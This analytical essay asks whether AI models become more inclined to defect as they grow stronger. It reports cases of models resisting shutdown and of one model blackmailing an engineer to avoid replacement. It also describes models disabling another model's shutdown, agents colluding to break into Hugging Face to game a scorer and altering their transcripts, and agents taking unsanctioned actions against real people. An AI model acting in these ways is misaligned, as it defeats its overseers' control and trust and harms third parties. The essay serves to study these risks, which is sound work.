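In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one critic objected that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its task is reasoning exactly as the classic argument predicts. One of the researchers replied that the source of the goal matters, because another sentence in the prompt can override a goal that was set there, whereas a goal that the model carries from one conversation to the next would be much more dangerous. The critic answered that a model could rediscover the value of staying on in every new conversation, whatever its goal.

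The critic may well be right about the reasoning, but the researcher's distinction matters more for the flip argument. A model whose only goal is to finish its current maths problems has no reason to wait until it is stronger before disobeying. One with a lasting goal would have had good reason to accept the shutdown, since resisting it to finish a few problems could expose the model and lead its developers to retrain it.

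The results of Anthropic's blackmail tests are harder to attribute to ambiguity. Its model Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It threatened to expose him in about 84 per cent of runs. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, a LessWrong post, notes that explicit warnings in the prompt did not stop such behaviour, and that models sometimes resorted to blackmail when replacement was the only threat. But the scenario left the model few milder ways to object. It also changed the model's prospects rather than its strength, so it is closer to the Janissaries' fear of a new army than to the case of a rising power.

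### Whether stronger models resisted more

Differences in how companies train their models seem to explain more of the variation in disobedience than differences in strength do. In Palisade's tests, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were of roughly similar ability, but a single sentence separated their rates of disobedience by up to 72 percentage points. Thorstad thinks the results for the other twelve models could well count as evidence against widespread resistance. Palisade's highest rates did come from the most capable models it tested, which looks like support for the flip argument. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also told reporters that disobedience has become more pronounced as models have improved.

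Palisade's measure is also biased towards finding a link between disobedience and capability, because it counted only successful resistance. Suppose two models try to avoid shutdown in 90 per cent of runs. If one succeeds in 95 per cent of its attempts and the other in 10 per cent, their measured resistance rates are 86 and 9 per cent, although they are equally disobedient.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a later study, by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, of whether models would protect one another. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter of two Google models, disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. The larger Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall. The researchers say they did not stress the importance of finishing a task, whereas a Google DeepMind team found that scheming almost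 disappeared without such language. The study's results are hard to explain if models resist only to complete their own work.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) tests seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, with six kinds of interruption during programming work, some of it from real developers' logs. This is a better setting than a maths quiz because it is closer to ordinary use. But each model comes from a different company, so comparing them can't separate the effects of strength and training. Comparing successive models from one company would do that better, as long as the company kept its training methods much the same.

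### The break-in at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reported in August that the agents had obtained production credentials and limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with help from a Redwood Research employee, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

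The agents knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, so it was defection in the sense used here. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. METR's explanation fits better, since many of the agents were already confident that no solution existed. Either way, they were trying to get a passing score on a test that OpenAI had set.

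The Japanese officers who seized Manchuria in 1931 without their government's permission are a closer parallel to the agents than Roman guardsmen who killed emperors. The officers exceeded their orders in pursuit of what they took to be their mission, whereas the guardsmen wanted a different emperor or more money. But the officers believed they were serving Japan, while the agents knew OpenAI didn't want them to cheat.

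The attack also makes little sense if the agents were waiting for a better chance to rebel. It gave OpenAI a reason to deactivate the research model, encrypt it and bar its researchers from using it. Some agents risked failing their tasks to gather information for the others. METR found no sign that the agents were holding back for a larger revolt, though an agent whose run will soon end may have little reason to wait. METR did not investigate whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

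Disobedience at poor odds can still fit the inequality if obedience is worth almost nothing. An agent with an impossible task gets no score by following the rules. If failure carries no further penalty and cheating subtracts only 0.05, it should cheat at any chance of success above 5 per cent. OpenAI's figures fit this well. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and those 22 per cent made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. In proportion to their number, the unsolved tasks came up nearly 50 times as often as the rest.

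### Unsanctioned actions in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
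| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models might reflect its ability, its training or chance. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort. AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made agents believe the task had no legitimate solution, but other agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. It is also unclear how far the agents understood that the people they dealt with were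 real.

### Strength, time and access

A chatbot from 2023 could not have broken into Hugging Face, even if it had been inclined to. It was less capable, and developers also gave it fewer tools and less time to work alone. *The Law of Stop* observes that a model's output does nothing until a program carries it out. Capability, autonomy and access have grown together, so a rise in serious incidents doesn't show that models have become more inclined to disobey.

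OpenAI's investigation separates these causes a little, because it found changes in behavior that didn't require a stronger model. The same models were more likely to join the agents' exchanges when they had harder tasks and more room to reason. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by more than 99% with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products.

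Cheating also became more common while OpenAI was training the research model. The model was presumably becoming more capable at the time, but OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded it for cheating. It may therefore have cheated more out of learned habit, without judging whether it had become strong enough to rebel.

### Obedience or waiting

None of this rules out a model that is waiting to defect, because such a model would look obedient. IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes an internal OpenAI model that read about its coming shutdown in a staff conversation. The model considered arranging its own restart, then dropped the idea. It left handover notes, warned the researcher it was assisting and asked for the access it needed to move to the new system. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said this was not yet misalignment, but that a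 model preparing for shutdown could make other failures more serious. The model would have acted the same way whether it dropped the plan out of respect for its operators' wishes or because it expected them to notice.

Reading a model's reasoning can help tell these apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, quotes an agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face after concluding that the attack was malicious. That is better evidence of a scruple than silence would be. But METR also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. These alterations were obvious trials, and METR can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6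 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the transcripts.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to record such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the motives behind the worst. Experiments could also help if they vary only defection's apparent chance of success and keep the model, the task and the working time fixed. A loyal model should obey throughout, while one that is waiting for an opportunity should obey only until its chances look good. The experiment works only if the model believes the odds it is shown.

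More capable models are probably better at hiding disloyalty, so a clean test record is weaker evidence of loyalty when it comes from a stronger model. Suppose people think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is disloyal and waiting for an opportunity to defect. If testing would expose such a model half the time, a clean result lowers that chance to 11 per cent. If testing would expose it only one time in twenty, a clean result lowers the chance to just over 19 per cent.
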